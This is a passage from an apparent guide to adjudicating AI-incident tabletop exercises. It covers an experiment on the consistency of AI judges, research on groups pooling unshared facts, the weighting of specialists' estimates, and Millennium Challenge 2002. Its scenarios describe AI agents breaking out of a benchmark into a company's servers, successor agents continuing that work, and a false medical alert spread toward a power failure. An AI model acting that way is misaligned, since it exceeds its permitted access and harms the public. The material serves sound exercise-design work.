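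An adjudicator who doesn't know whether the AI agents have left the records system can use the same approach and ask the group to decide twice, first assuming that they have and then assuming that they haven't. If the group makes the same choice both times, the unknown odds don't matter for that decision. If the choices differ, the organisers have learned which fact officials would most need in a real incident. Asking twice takes time and would quickly become tedious if the facilitator did it every turn, so it suits one or two important rulings.

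### An experiment with the dice held fixed

Daniel Epstein, of Monash University and the consultancy Long Game Project, has tried to measure how much the adjudicator affects results. His October 2026 preprint, *Thumb on the scale*, uses a matrix-style exercise about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The exercise covers what investigators could prove afterwards. Its seven roles include the laboratory, the investigators, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents.

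Epstein took 378 actions from nine games, 42 from each. The players followed a fixed script, so they never reacted to a ruling. He then had different adjudicators rule on every action again, using the original dice rolls. If an action succeeded under one adjudicator and failed under another, the difference had to come from the adjudicators.

He compared four arrangements:

- **Rigid:** the exercise's published rules set the result.
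- **Semi-rigid:** an AI judge started from the rules and could adjust them within limits, giving its reasons.
- **Free:** an AI judge set the difficulty itself and treated the player's stated odds as one more claim.
- **Panel:** four AI judges from different developers each ruled freely, and the median of their odds decided.

The single judges were Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

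#### One action, two results

In one example, a player states that an action has a 60% chance of success. The rules convert this into a target of 9 on a 20-sided die, using the formula (100 − 60) / 5 + 1. The die shows 10, and a bonus of 2 brings the total to 12, so the action succeeds. The bonus depends on the player's resources and on the number of reasons the player has for success minus the number against, up to a limit of three either way.

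When Gemini rules freely on the same action, it sets the target at 12 and adds nothing, so the 10 is now too low and the action fails.

The player succeeds on a roll of 7 or more under the rules, a 70% chance, but needs 12 or more under Gemini's ruling, a 45% chance. The two rulings give opposite results only on rolls from 7 to 11, so even a large disagreement about the odds would not show in the result three times out of four.

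The rules are too generous to treat as the correct answer here. Players claimed a 59% chance of success on average, but their average chance under the rules was 74%. The target also depended on the player's own claim, whereas a traditional rulebook would base it on independent data. Epstein acknowledges that calling his method "rigid" therefore stretches the usual meaning of the word.

#### The same judge on a second run

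The clearest result is that AI judges were more consistent under semi-rigid adjudication than under free adjudication. When each judge was run again on the same actions, Opus changed 2.9% of outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 15.9% under the free one, while Gemini changed 6.1% and 13.5%. In a game of 42 actions, that is roughly one to three changed outcomes under the semi-rigid method and six or seven under the free one, with the same players, dice and judge.

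Replacing one AI judge with the other changed the results by only about three percentage points more than running the same judge again did, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. For an organiser who wants consistent rulings, giving the AI judge a rulebook probably matters more than choosing the best AI.

As Epstein points out, some of this was predictable because a judge that starts from a fixed number has less room to vary, so the useful finding is the size of the difference. Copying the rulebook does not fully explain it, because Opus was more consistent than Gemini even though it kept the rulebook's target in only 16% of its semi-rigid rulings, compared with 93% for Gemini.

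#### The panel and the success rate

The panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rules had produced, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because most of these changes offset each other, the number of successes rose only from 271 (72%) to 279 (74%). Anyone who checked the panel for bias by looking at its success rate would have seen no cause for concern.

Two games with the same number of successes can leave players with very different problems on the next turn, depending on which actions succeed. Suppose the cyber specialist isolates the records system but the communication specialist fails to calm the control room. The region then has safe records and a staffing crisis. If the results were reversed, it would have a calm control room and corrupted records.

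The panel's internal disagreement did not show which rulings were fragile, although Epstein had expected it to. The outcome changed in 9% of the cases where the four judges were close together and in about 11% of those where they were far apart. The judges could also answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 individual rulings. Human specialists may well be different, since a power engineer who knows nothing about laboratories will often admit it. Still, an organiser who uses AI judges shouldn't assume that they will indicate when they lack the knowledge to rule.

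#### Fifteen rulings behind a finding

Epstein checked whether four findings that the Long Game Project had already published from the exercise would hold under a different adjudicator. One finding, which depended on just 15 rulings, was that the next generation of AI agents takes up the work of its predecessors. This happened in six of the nine games under the published rules, in all nine under the panel, and in six to eight under the single judges. Whenever Epstein ran a judge a second time, the count rose or fell.

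Another finding, that the players adopt a condition on the release of future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every adjudicator's first run, and in eight of the nine on one repeat run.

Epstein hypothesizes from four cases that a finding based on many rulings is generally harder to overturn. Two of the cases fit this less well. Findings based on 11 and 76 rulings each changed under two of the six AI arrangements, while the finding based on 15 changed under four. How close each ruling was to going the other way presumably matters too. The number of rulings is a good warning sign but doesn't measure how reliable a finding is.

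#### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment measures the consistency of rulings but cannot measure their accuracy, because the exercise has no correct answers and Epstein did not ask human adjudicators to rule on the same actions. A rulebook gives the same ruling every time, even if that ruling is wrong. The results therefore support semi-rigid adjudication for an organiser who wants repeatable rulings from an AI, but they don't show that semi-rigid adjudication produces better rulings.

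These figures also come from a single scenario, two main AI judges and players who could not respond. In a live game, a changed result in the second turn would change what players attempt in the third, so the effect on the whole story could be larger than these figures, or the players might compensate for it. The AI judges saw less of the game than a human umpire would. The repeat runs took place six weeks after the first, so updates to the AI systems in between may explain part of the inconsistency.

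The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Epstein founded the Long Game Project, the consultancy whose exercise he was testing, and it could benefit if more people used these methods. He also used Anthropic's Claude to write the analysis scripts and draft the text, and one of the judges, Opus 5, is a version of Claude. Epstein discloses all this and openly reports that one of his predictions failed, but an independent team should still repeat the work, ideally with human adjudicators.

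For now, the results apply most directly to games in which an AI decides what happens, such as the Contrary Research game with its AI game master. Naval War College gamers warned in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that more technology does not necessarily make a wargame more rigorous, and an AI that decides outcomes without a rulebook seems to be a good example.

### Keeping track of the rulings

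Most of the remedies take little effort and work with any method. The most useful is a log in which the control team records each important ruling and the reason for it before the players hear the result. An entry in the laboratory game might read, "A quarter of the afternoon shift stays at home. No data. Facilitator's guess, because the rumour reached staff before the denial." This takes half a minute to write and prevents the guess from being presented as fact in the report. Epstein takes this advice from a 2004 report on wargame failures by the American research organisation CNA, which recommends recording the main assumptions behind each assessment.

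Analysts need the log because, according to the course notes in *Adjudication*, a replay of the events is rarely adequate for analysis without the players' reasoning and enough records to trace an odd result to its source. When players dispute a ruling, the organisers can sometimes go back and continue from the opposite result. But the players will remember what happened the first time and may become more cautious, and most exercises don't have a spare hour to do this.

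The control team should record disagreement as well as the final ruling. If the hospital IT manager thought that wards could cope using paper records and the facilitator decided that they couldn't, the log should include both opinions. The spread of estimates in a matrix game still shows who to question, but Epstein's panel is a reason not to rely on it as a warning. Following Downes-Martin, the organisers should also ask the adjudicators what they expected the players to do and whether they were steering towards a particular problem.

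Epstein cites a UK Ministry of Defence handbook that recommends rotating adjudicators. This makes sense because a problem that recurs under three different facilitators is less likely to come from one person's view of the world. Changing facilitators mid-game may confuse the players, though, so it is simpler to rotate between sessions. An organiser with only one session can give the log to a second adjudicator afterwards, with the original rulings hidden, and compare the two sets of rulings. Epstein plans a small test of this kind, in which two human wargamers would rule on 40 of his actions without seeing the AI judges' rulings.

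Finally, the analysts should count the rulings behind each conclusion before they publish it. In the laboratory game, the conclusion that a false medical alert could threaten the power supply depends on about two rulings: that many people believed the claim of a cover-up, and that a quarter of the shift stayed at home. If either ruling had gone the other way, the threat would have disappeared. The analysts should still report the conclusion, but as a possibility that the organisers should take to a real power operator. The seminar game's discovery that nobody knew who could order the records system offline depends on no rulings. The specialists revealed it themselves when the facilitator asked, and it would still be true if every guess about the agents were wrong.

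## How specialist knowledge is used or lost

A facilitator's question can reveal what a group doesn't know, but a specialist may know something important that nobody thinks to ask about. That knowledge can affect the exercise only if the specialist mentions it, people from other fields understand and believe it, and the game allows it to change the result.

### One fact in four formats

Suppose only the power specialist knows of a drawback to the hospitals' request for a guaranteed power supply. The operator would have to move the hospitals to a protected line, and switching lines nearly always cuts their power for about thirty seconds. Power engineers hardly think about this, because the lights come straight back on.

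In the scripted exercise, the 10:30 message is a question about whether the operator will guarantee the supply. The designers expect the answer to be yes, and nobody asks how the operator would do it. If the power specialist mentions the interruption anyway, the facilitator can note it, but the next message stays the same. The interruption changes events only if a designer heard about it while writing the list. Scripting does give designers months to interview people who could never spare a day for an exercise, but the designers have to know what to ask.

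In a seminar game, the facilitator can ask what guaranteeing the supply would involve, and the answer can change the group's recommendation within minutes. If nobody asks, the interruption comes up only if the power specialist thinks it is worth mentioning. Even then, if the specialist calls it "a momentary loss on transfer", the others may take it for a technicality and move on.

The rules of a matrix game require players to look for reasons why an action might fail, so if somebody else proposes the switch, the power specialist will probably mention the drawback. If the specialist proposes it, the only person who knows about the drawback has the least reason to raise it. The other players don't know about it and can't object, so the action succeeds automatically and an uninterrupted supply becomes an established fact in the game.

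To influence the team's choice in free play, the power specialist only has to persuade teammates, who might agree to delay the switch. But the specialist's knowledge affects the result only if the control team also knows about the interruption. If the specialist doesn't mention it in the team's orders and nobody on the control team has worked for a power company, the hospitals will move to the protected line without any loss of power.

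### Hidden profiles

Reports on AI exercises usually list what groups concluded, but seldom what a member knew and did not say. The best evidence on unshared facts comes from psychology experiments on hidden profiles, in which each group member holds facts that the others lack and the group can identify the best choice only by combining them.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, four of them bad. Candidate A had eight good ones, and the other two candidates had four each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read all four of A's bad attributes but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. Together, the four members still had the full description, and the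 researchers had warned them that the other members might know things they did not.

Of the 18 groups in which everyone read everything, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with divided information, only 18% did. Discussion did not correct the members' first impressions. In one version of the experiment, 61% of members preferred candidate B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. Members also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion, although most had already read them. Their memory of facts against the winner did not improve as much.

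In 25 groups, three members initially preferred one candidate and the fourth preferred another. The fourth member's candidate never won, which is relevant to specialists who are alone in their field. Some of those lone members may have been wrong, since the 25 include groups in which everyone had read all the information. But all seven groups that chose A even though information was divided among their members had begun with at least two members who favoured A.

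Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to only one of them then has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact known to all four has a 76% chance, because the group misses it only if nobody mentions it (1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76). Stasser and Titus also expected people to bring up facts that supported the choice they already preferred. According to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, people tend to repeat facts that everyone knows, and listeners don't correct for the repetition.

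A meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when everyone had all of them, according to a later study, *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two more results from the meta-analysis. The quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with how many of the unique facts the group pooled, and a weaker correlation of 0.25 with how far the discussion concentrated on those facts. This suggests that a facilitator should make sure every specialist's facts come up, even if the group spends little time on each, although the correlations don't show that mentioning the facts caused the better decisions.

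Even when a discussion brings up every relevant fact, people may not use them all. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information and then the record of a discussion that contained all the facts. The participants hardly ever found the best choice, apparently because they judged new facts by whether they fitted the preference they already had. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups still chose the worse option even though researchers paid participants and gave them the same goals.

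#### Can students stand in for experts?

An organiser can't use these experiments to estimate how often a group of specialists will fail. The "best" candidate was only the one that the combined facts favoured, and Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that most members would start out preferring someone else. In an exercise, nobody arranges the facts to mislead people, and specialists who agree at the start may well be right.

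The students had also only just read their facts and could not tell which ones were unique. A power engineer has years of experience and a name card that shows everyone else what to ask about. This should help, because making it clear who knows what is one of the measures that Nicholson and colleagues list as having improved both information sharing and the decision.

In other ways, specialists have a harder task than the students did. Anyone can understand a candidate's position on dormitory rules, but a doctor may not understand what a power engineer means by a transfer. Specialists may also have an employer to protect or a senior official in the room. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* reports that trained decision-makers failed to share information in the same way, though a blog's summary is weak evidence. The experiments are good evidence that groups can lose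 a fact only one member knows, but they give little basis for estimating how often this happens among experts.

### The outvoted specialist

In a matrix game with estimative probability, the power specialist may explain the interruption clearly and still have no effect on the odds. Suppose the emergency planner, now playing the regional committee, orders the operator to move the hospitals to the protected line by 11:00 without interrupting their power. The planner and the cyber, public health and communication specialists each put the chance of success at 70%. The power specialist, who has made this switch dozens of times, puts it at 10%.

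The estimates are 10, 70, 70, 70 and 70, so the median is 70%. It would still be 70% if the power specialist had written zero, or if one colleague changed their estimate to 10%. The specialist has to convince two colleagues to lower the median. If 10% is right, the action should succeed only on a percentage roll of 10 or less, but the group will count any roll up to 70 as a success, so the result will be wrong on 60 rolls out of 100.

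The median guards against one person's wild guess, but here it discards the only estimate based on experience. Nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether an extreme estimate was a wild guess or came from experience. The mean is 58%, which is closer to the specialist's view but still implies that success is more likely than failure. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a book chapter on expert advice in conservation, suggests the mean may be better when there is reason to believe that extreme estimates contain important information.

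The four estimates of 70% may also depend on the same evidence. If all four people relied on one sentence in the briefing about a protected line, the group has in effect counted that sentence four times. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes a similar problem in a criminal case. Three people know the same two facts that suggest guilt, and each also knows one fact that suggests innocence, which the others don't know. Each has more evidence for guilt, so all three vote to convict, but together they have three facts for innocence and two for guilt.

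#### When the specialist deserves more weight

Deferring to the specialist on everything would be a mistake. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* reports that speciality, years of experience and recommendations from colleagues usually don't predict how accurate an expert's estimates will be under uncertainty. Experts do better at predictable tasks with regular feedback. Weather forecasters, for example, are very accurate.

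The power specialist has made the switch many times and seen the results, so the group should take the 10% very seriously. If the question were what the AI agents will do next, the cyber specialist would have relevant training but no comparable experience, because nobody has watched these agents in dozens of hospitals. Before giving an expert extra weight, a facilitator can ask how often the expert has seen this happen and how they found out whether their judgment was right.

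### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to have the specialist speak first. This takes a minute, and the group hears the fact before it has formed a view. However, the others may then copy the specialist and keep their own doubts to themselves, which removes the benefit of asking several people. The organisers also have to know in advance who the relevant specialist is.

It is safer for the specialist to give only the facts at first and to write down the estimate privately. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which some groups exchanged facts before preferences and others did the reverse. The hidden profile was solved by 40% of the groups that began with facts and 7% of the others. That is a large improvement for a small change in the agenda, although most of the groups that began with facts still failed.

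Another remedy is to estimate twice. Everyone writes a private estimate, hears the reasons behind the group's different figures, and then privately estimates again. The power specialist might explain that the switch went smoothly on only one of the last ten attempts. If two colleagues then write 20% and the other two write 50%, the median falls from 70% to 20%. Nobody has to decide beforehand who the expert is, and a colleague with a good reason to disagree can still do so.

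*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* reports that discussion after a private estimate usually improves accuracy, sometimes only because people discover that they had understood the question differently. But in one study it cites, of 211 teams, discussion helped only when the more accurate members were already more confident than the rest. If a power specialist is hesitant and a planner is confident, the second estimate could therefore be worse than the first. The procedure also takes time, so when each action gets seven or eight minutes, the facilitator can probably repeat the estimate only when the first estimates are far apart.

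Giving the specialist a veto over what is physically impossible would stop the group from voting that a generator can run without fuel. The veto would not help in this example, because something with a 10% chance is not impossible. A specialist who wants to win an argument may also call something impossible when it is only difficult or against company policy. The facilitator should therefore ask exactly what prevents the action and whether anything could change that. Using the veto too freely would also eliminate unusual ideas the exercise was meant to explore.

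Organisers can also weight the estimates. If the power specialist's estimate counts for half of the total and the other four share the rest, the weighted mean is 40%. Choosing the weights is difficult. The best-supported method is to ask everyone test questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* cites a review in which this method did better than equal weights in 74% of 73 case studies. But someone has to write good test questions for each field, and participants may resent a test that shows their judgement counts for less. This is a lot of work for one afternoon's exercise, though it may be worthwhile if the same group meets regularly.

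#### Cheaper additions

Asking experts for a range as well as a single figure takes little extra time. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014) warns that a single figure hides how confident an expert is. The power specialist might write "10%, and almost certainly between 5% and 20%", while the communication specialist writes "70%, but it could be anything". The group can then see that the first estimate rests on knowledge and the second is close to a guess. The facilitator still needs one number for the dice, and some experts will give ranges that are too narrow.

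A second specialist from the same field can help too. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three and found that groups decided better when members disagreed before the discussion. It may also help if the two specialists already know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify a suspect from clues. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when members held different clues. Joint exercises often bring strangers together, so inviting two colleagues from the power company could be worth the extra seat.

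If nobody disagrees, the facilitator can appoint a devil's advocate to criticise the plan. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but they also had more personal conflict, which might make the decision harder to carry out. This could be a serious problem for a hospital and a power company that have to work together in a real emergency.

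How the facilitator words a question may also matter. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook fewer unique facts if they believe their problem has a demonstrably correct answer. "How long will the power be off?" has such an answer, unlike "Are we comfortable with the switch?"

### Where the specialist sits

Many exercises can get only one specialist from a given field, and some get none. Organisers who find a power specialist, for example, have to decide where that person's knowledge will be most useful.

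| Place | What the specialist can change | How the knowledge can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Player | The choices of one team | The control team may rule without it |
| Adviser to a team | The team's choices, if it asks or listens | Players may not know what to ask |
| Member of the control team | The results of everyone's actions | Players may never consider an option that the specialist knows |
| Reviewer afterwards | The published findings | The players have already gone home |

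A specialist who plays has to make decisions under pressure, so the organisers learn how someone from a power company would balance the hospitals' request against worn equipment. A specialist who advises can explain the equipment without having to make the decision. The Naval War College uses advisers in Halsey Alfa, a research programme in which student officers play both sides of a naval conflict and faculty advise them. Burns and colleagues report that the players are free to depart from official doctrine. The risk is that a respected adviser takes over and the team carries out that person's plan.

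On the control team, the power specialist can rule that the switch interrupts the supply even if no player expected it. But the specialist mostly reacts to what others propose, and can't easily suggest a better way to protect the hospitals without helping one side. As a reviewer, the specialist has the most time and can check the log against company records. A busy engineer is also more likely to agree to an hour's review than to a whole day. But a reviewer can only correct the report, and can't find out what the players would have done with the right information.

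If an exercise has only one electricity specialist, that person should usually be a player in a seminar game, because everyone hears the whole discussion. In free play with secret moves, the specialist may be more useful on the control team, because a wrong ruling about the power supply would affect every team. The regional team can then have a player with a written brief on how the power company normally behaves.

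### When the experts disagree

Experts on the control team may disagree with each other. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for the Naval War College's wargaming department, argued in the 2022 proceedings edited by Burns and colleagues that experts follow rules even under free adjudication. Because each expert has built those rules from personal experience, he argued, two qualified people can reach opposite conclusions.

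Pellegrino calls one result "SME-on-SME violence", where SME stands for subject-matter expert. When the players receive a report of what happened that contradicts their expectations, they conclude that the adjudicators don't know what they are doing. The adjudicators, who know about moves the players haven't seen, think the same of the players. Some players then decide the game is unrealistic and stop taking it seriously.

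Like Downes-Martin, he doubts that experts have the experience a new situation calls for. Naval officers practise their work in peacetime, and he was not sure anyone could tell him how to repel 20 bombers from the sea.

Adjudicators have little time to resolve such disagreements in large games. In one of the college's games, Global 14B, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. When there are two moves a day, the adjudicators have about two hours, and sorting the orders can take up to a third of that time. The college therefore puts the adjudicators in one room and has them talk through a set sequence of steps before reaching a result.

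Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA is more optimistic in the same proceedings. He expects experts to contribute what they know, debate it and compromise on a plausible outcome, though he acknowledges that Pellegrino's talk may cast doubt on this. A compromise lets the game continue, but it can produce a result that none of the experts believes. If one expert says the hospitals will lose power for thirty seconds because the switch will work normally, and another says two hours because the worn equipment will fail, they might settle on one hour, which neither of them expects.

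When two experts disagree, the lead adjudicator should ask what fact would settle the argument. If it is the condition of the equipment, the adjudicator can decide whether the equipment is sound or worn, tell the experts to rule consistently with that decision from then on, and record the question for the power company. If the experts agree on the facts but disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, they should leave that choice to the players.

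### Who owns the links between domains?

Experts can also agree completely and still miss something, because each has considered only one step. The college sometimes groups its adjudicators by area of warfare. This helps specialists check each other's work, but in an AI exercise it could put the cyber experts at one table and the power experts at another, with nobody responsible for judging how events in one field affect the other. The college has also grouped adjudicators by country or region, which in an AI exercise would mix the fields.

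In the laboratory scenario, the power specialist is right that a thirty-second interruption won't harm the power network, and the public health specialist is right that the laboratory can check the outbreak alert by telephone as long as its machines are running. But the machines have no backup power and take two hours to restart and recalibrate after even a short interruption. If the hospitals and their laboratory move to the protected line at 11:00, the laboratory can't test anything until 13:00, and the communication specialist has nothing to announce at noon.

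This is harder to notice than the hidden profile in the student experiment. A student could recognize one of a candidate's good points without knowing the others. The thirty seconds and the two hours seem unimportant until someone puts them together, so neither specialist has a reason to mention theirs.

The specialists' estimates can mislead for the same reason. Suppose the power specialist gives a 95% chance that the hospitals will have power at noon, and the public health specialist gives a 90% chance that the laboratory can check the alert by then if it has power. Multiplying the two gives about 86%, but even if both estimates are right, the calculation leaves out the interruption.

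*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* recommends breaking a problem into stages and estimating the chance of each later stage assuming the earlier one has happened. The power specialist puts the chance of a switch without interruption at 10%. The public health specialist can then estimate a 90% chance of checking the alert by noon if the machines keep running, and a 5% chance if they lose power at 11:00. The overall chance is (0.10 × 0.90) + (0.90 × 0.05), or about 14%, without counting the small risk of a longer power failure.

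To find such problems, an organiser can give every link an owner. Whenever a plan depends on one field supplying something to another, the specialist on the receiving side owns the link, because that person knows what would cause trouble. Before the group adopts the plan, the owner asks the supplier three questions:

- What exactly will we receive, and when?
- What will change for us while you do it?
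- How will we know if it has failed?

Asking the second question would have revealed the interruption. The public health specialist asks what laboratory staff will notice during the switch, the power specialist says the lights will go out for half a minute, and the public health specialist realises how this would affect the machines. The notetaker writes the link as one sentence, such as "Moving the hospitals to the protected line stops laboratory testing for two hours", and both specialists confirm it. The group can now telephone the laboratory before the switch.

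Checking each link takes a few minutes. Four fields have 12 possible links, counting each direction separately, and six fields have 30, so the group should check only the links that its current plan uses. In free play, the owner and the supplier may be on different teams, in which case a member of the control team has to ask the questions. The practice follows from the research on unshared facts but still needs to be tested in an AI exercise.

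An owner may also fail to ask the right question. To guard against this, the facilitator can tell the group that it is 13:00, the plan has failed, and the alert is still spreading, then ask everyone to write down what went wrong. Nicholson and colleagues tested a similar exercise in a hiring task. Groups imagined that their decision had turned out badly and looked for the reasons, which improved both their exchange of information and their decisions. A hiring task is much simpler than a regional emergency, but a group that has to explain why the laboratory is silent at 13:00 has a good reason to ask about its power supply.

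Some links lead to a field that nobody in the room works in. For example, the plan to telephone the laboratory depends on the telephone network, which none of the four specialists runs. The notetaker should mark that link as having no owner, and the organisers can take the three questions to a telephone company the next day.

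## How participants find routes the designers did not write

Organisers can follow up a link that has no owner only if somebody has noticed it. Designers can't notice every link themselves, however long they prepare. As the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in his 1987 essay "The Role of War Games and Exercises", nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him" (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things*, 2020).

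Games also motivate people and let them try out policies they would not yet want to propose seriously. Schelling saw no reason in principle why ordinary analysis couldn't produce the same insights, but an analyst working alone cannot produce an idea that would only occur to somebody else.

Other players have such ideas because they have had different jobs and worry about different things. An opponent also gains by finding whatever the other side has neglected, which is why *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* recommends human opponents. Because players react to each other, they soon reach situations that none of them had in mind at the start.

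Schelling's point shows that designers need other people, but it doesn't settle which format to use, because a colleague who reads the draft scenario could also supply ideas they missed. The same limit applies to groups. A dozen cybersecurity specialists can't list what would occur to none of them, so the choice of participants limits which routes they can find in any format.

Players sometimes surprise designers by not escalating. A participant in early American crisis games told the broadcaster WGBH that he had expected situations that would escalate to the brink of nuclear war to be easy to invent. The designers of his first game wanted to study events at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, but after many games nothing much had ever happened there. If the designers had scripted the escalation, they would not have seen the players' reluctance.

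### What counts as unscripted

The designers may have known about an unscripted route and left it out to save time. Saying that the route was new to them is therefore a stronger claim than saying it was unscripted, and saying that it was new to the field is a much stronger one.

In the scripted version of the laboratory scenario, the designers had not thought of the telephone call to the laboratory, but a laboratory manager would have thought it obvious. The discovery was still useful, because planners who forgot the call in an exercise may also have left it out of their region's real emergency plan. The route from a false medical alert to a power failure could be new to the field, but only people who know the earlier work on hospitals and power supply could judge whether it is.

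Checking whether a route was new to the designers takes little effort. Before the exercise, each designer writes down every route they can think of, and someone outside the team keeps the lists. Without the lists, a designer who hears a good idea may mistakenly remember having already thought of it.

In an exercise that spans several domains, a new route will often come from connecting familiar facts, such as the minimum staffing of a control room and the effect of rumours on attendance.

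### Where a new route gets lost

A route can drop out at any of six points before it reaches the published findings.

| How the route is lost | Scripted exercise | Seminar game | Matrix game | Free play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of it | Participants concentrate on the prepared questions | Depends mostly on the guests and the facilitator's questions | Less likely, because players must also look for reasons why actions might fail | Less likely, because opponents look for neglected weaknesses |
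| Nobody voices it | Likely when the next message is due | Likely if one person dominates | Likely for a player's second-best idea, because each has one action a turn | Likely for any idea the team discards |
| Someone rules it out | The facilitator returns to the script | The facilitator moves the discussion on | The group or facilitator thinks it impossible | The control team forbids it |
| The dice go against it | Does not arise | Rarely arises | Common | Depends on the rules |
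| The next event takes no account of it | Usual | Usual if the next turn is already written | Rare | Rare, unless the timetable is fixed |
| The notes leave it out | Likely if notetakers record only expected responses | Less likely, with one discussion to follow | Likely if the action failed | Likely, because teams talk in separate rooms |

No format is best in every respect. A seminar game may bring out more ideas than free play because everybody hears the whole discussion, but in one of RAND's exercises the second turn is the same whatever the group proposed in the first. In free play, a team may consider five options and submit two. The other three go unrecorded unless the organisers ask for them, so each team should hand in its discarded options with its orders. Players in matrix games could also write down the action they nearly chose.

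Playing a role helps people speak candidly. Schelling noted that players cast as a foreign leader or a terrorist can criticise their own government's policies with little risk. A power company employee may find it easier to point out the company's weaknesses while playing its opponent than in a meeting with managers.

Designers can also rule out routes before the exercise starts. A fixed list of actions, like the one in Dstl's CONTESTED, rules out every route that needs an action not on the list.

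It is reasonable to expect more open formats to uncover more new routes, but the evidence for this comes from how the formats work and from practitioners' reports. Counting ideas from existing exercises would not be a fair test, because the exercises differ in length and in who plays. A fair comparison would give similar groups the same situation and the same amount of time in each format. Specialists would then judge the routes without knowing which format produced them.

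### When the dice go against a good idea

Suppose that in a matrix game the player who represents the AI agents wants to turn the false alert into a power failure. This takes four successful actions over four turns:

1. A rumour spreads that officials are hiding the outbreak.
2. Control-room staff who believe it stay at home.
3. The operator cannot find replacements for the afternoon shift.
4. The hospitals lose their supply.

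The group's median estimate is 70% for each action, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole route therefore has a 24% chance of success (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In 30% of runs the rumour never spreads, and the other players may not learn where the idea was heading. Under the two-dice rules, evenly balanced arguments give each step a 58% chance, so only about 12% of runs would reach the power failure.

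These odds are reasonable, because a chain of four uncertain events is less likely than any one of them. But the organisers wanted to know whether such a route exists, and a bad roll at the second step is no evidence that it doesn't. If they report only what happened in the game, they will leave this route out about three times in four, even though a power operator would surely want to know about it.

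The notetaker should therefore ask the player, privately if necessary, where the action is meant to lead. The notetaker can then log the whole route, the group's estimates and the step where the route failed. If time allows at the end, the group can also discuss the remaining steps, and may find that the third was the real weakness.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 is the best-known case of organisers overriding a route that a team had found. Congress required the US military to hold the exercise, which assessed Rapid Decisive Operations, a concept for fighting short campaigns, along with its supporting ideas. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it involved more than 13,500 people and combined real troops with computer-simulated ones.

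Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) is a later account based on the official report and interviews with most of the senior officials involved. The exercise cost $250 million and was set in 2007. A "blue" team of 350 played the US force. A "red" team of 90, led by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played a regional power widely taken to be Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, had said publicly that this was free play and that the red team could win.

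#### What the opposing team did

The blue team began with an ultimatum whose last demand was surrender. Van Riper reasoned that his fictional government could not accept and that an American attack would follow, so he decided to strike first. When the fleet came within range, he attacked it with missiles and small boats at once. Zenko writes that 19 ships sank, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper remembered the attack taking five or ten minutes.

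The attack was not in the script and it shocked the organisers, but the blue team had some warning. In his own report on the exercise, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) describes an air rehearsal the day before the ultimatum expired. It used about two-thirds of the aircraft planned for the attack, and he saw no reaction from the blue team. An assessment dated 15 July had also noted signs that red forces were training to hit a valuable ship with several weapons almost simultaneously. Nobody on the blue team seems to have used this information to change the plan.

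#### What the organisers reset

Real troops were waiting at American bases to practise landing by air and sea, and they could hardly do that if the fleet supporting them had been sunk. Kernan had the control team refloat the ships, and told Zenko that he didn't have much choice.

According to Van Riper's report, the control team ruled that the attack had destroyed just four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. He writes that the control team arrived at this figure by working out how few ships the blue team needed to continue. If so, the organisers set the losses to keep the exercise on schedule but recorded them as an estimate of what the missiles would have done.

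#### The limits that followed

The red team's freedom was limited from the start. It could not begin a significant attack at night because the organisers lacked the staff to run the exercise around the clock. After the sinking, the control team changed the night rules twice in two days, and the last version let only the blue team start fighting on land.

According to Zenko, the control team then also forbade the red team to fire on the aircraft bringing in troops, and told it to put its air defences where the blue team could easily destroy them. From 29 July the exercise director gave instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser.

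His report describes how the control team then worked backwards from the results it wanted. When the blue team could not assemble enough strength to attack four disputed islands, the control team had the defenders of two of them surrender. When the blue team could not find the red commander, the control team scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

The red team asked to include an attack on a transport aircraft, but the control team refused because the computer that held the blue deployment plan had too little memory to change the plan. Terrorist groups on the red side carried out a number of successful attacks, but Van Riper reports that most had no measurable effect because nobody adjudicated them.

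#### The organisers' defence

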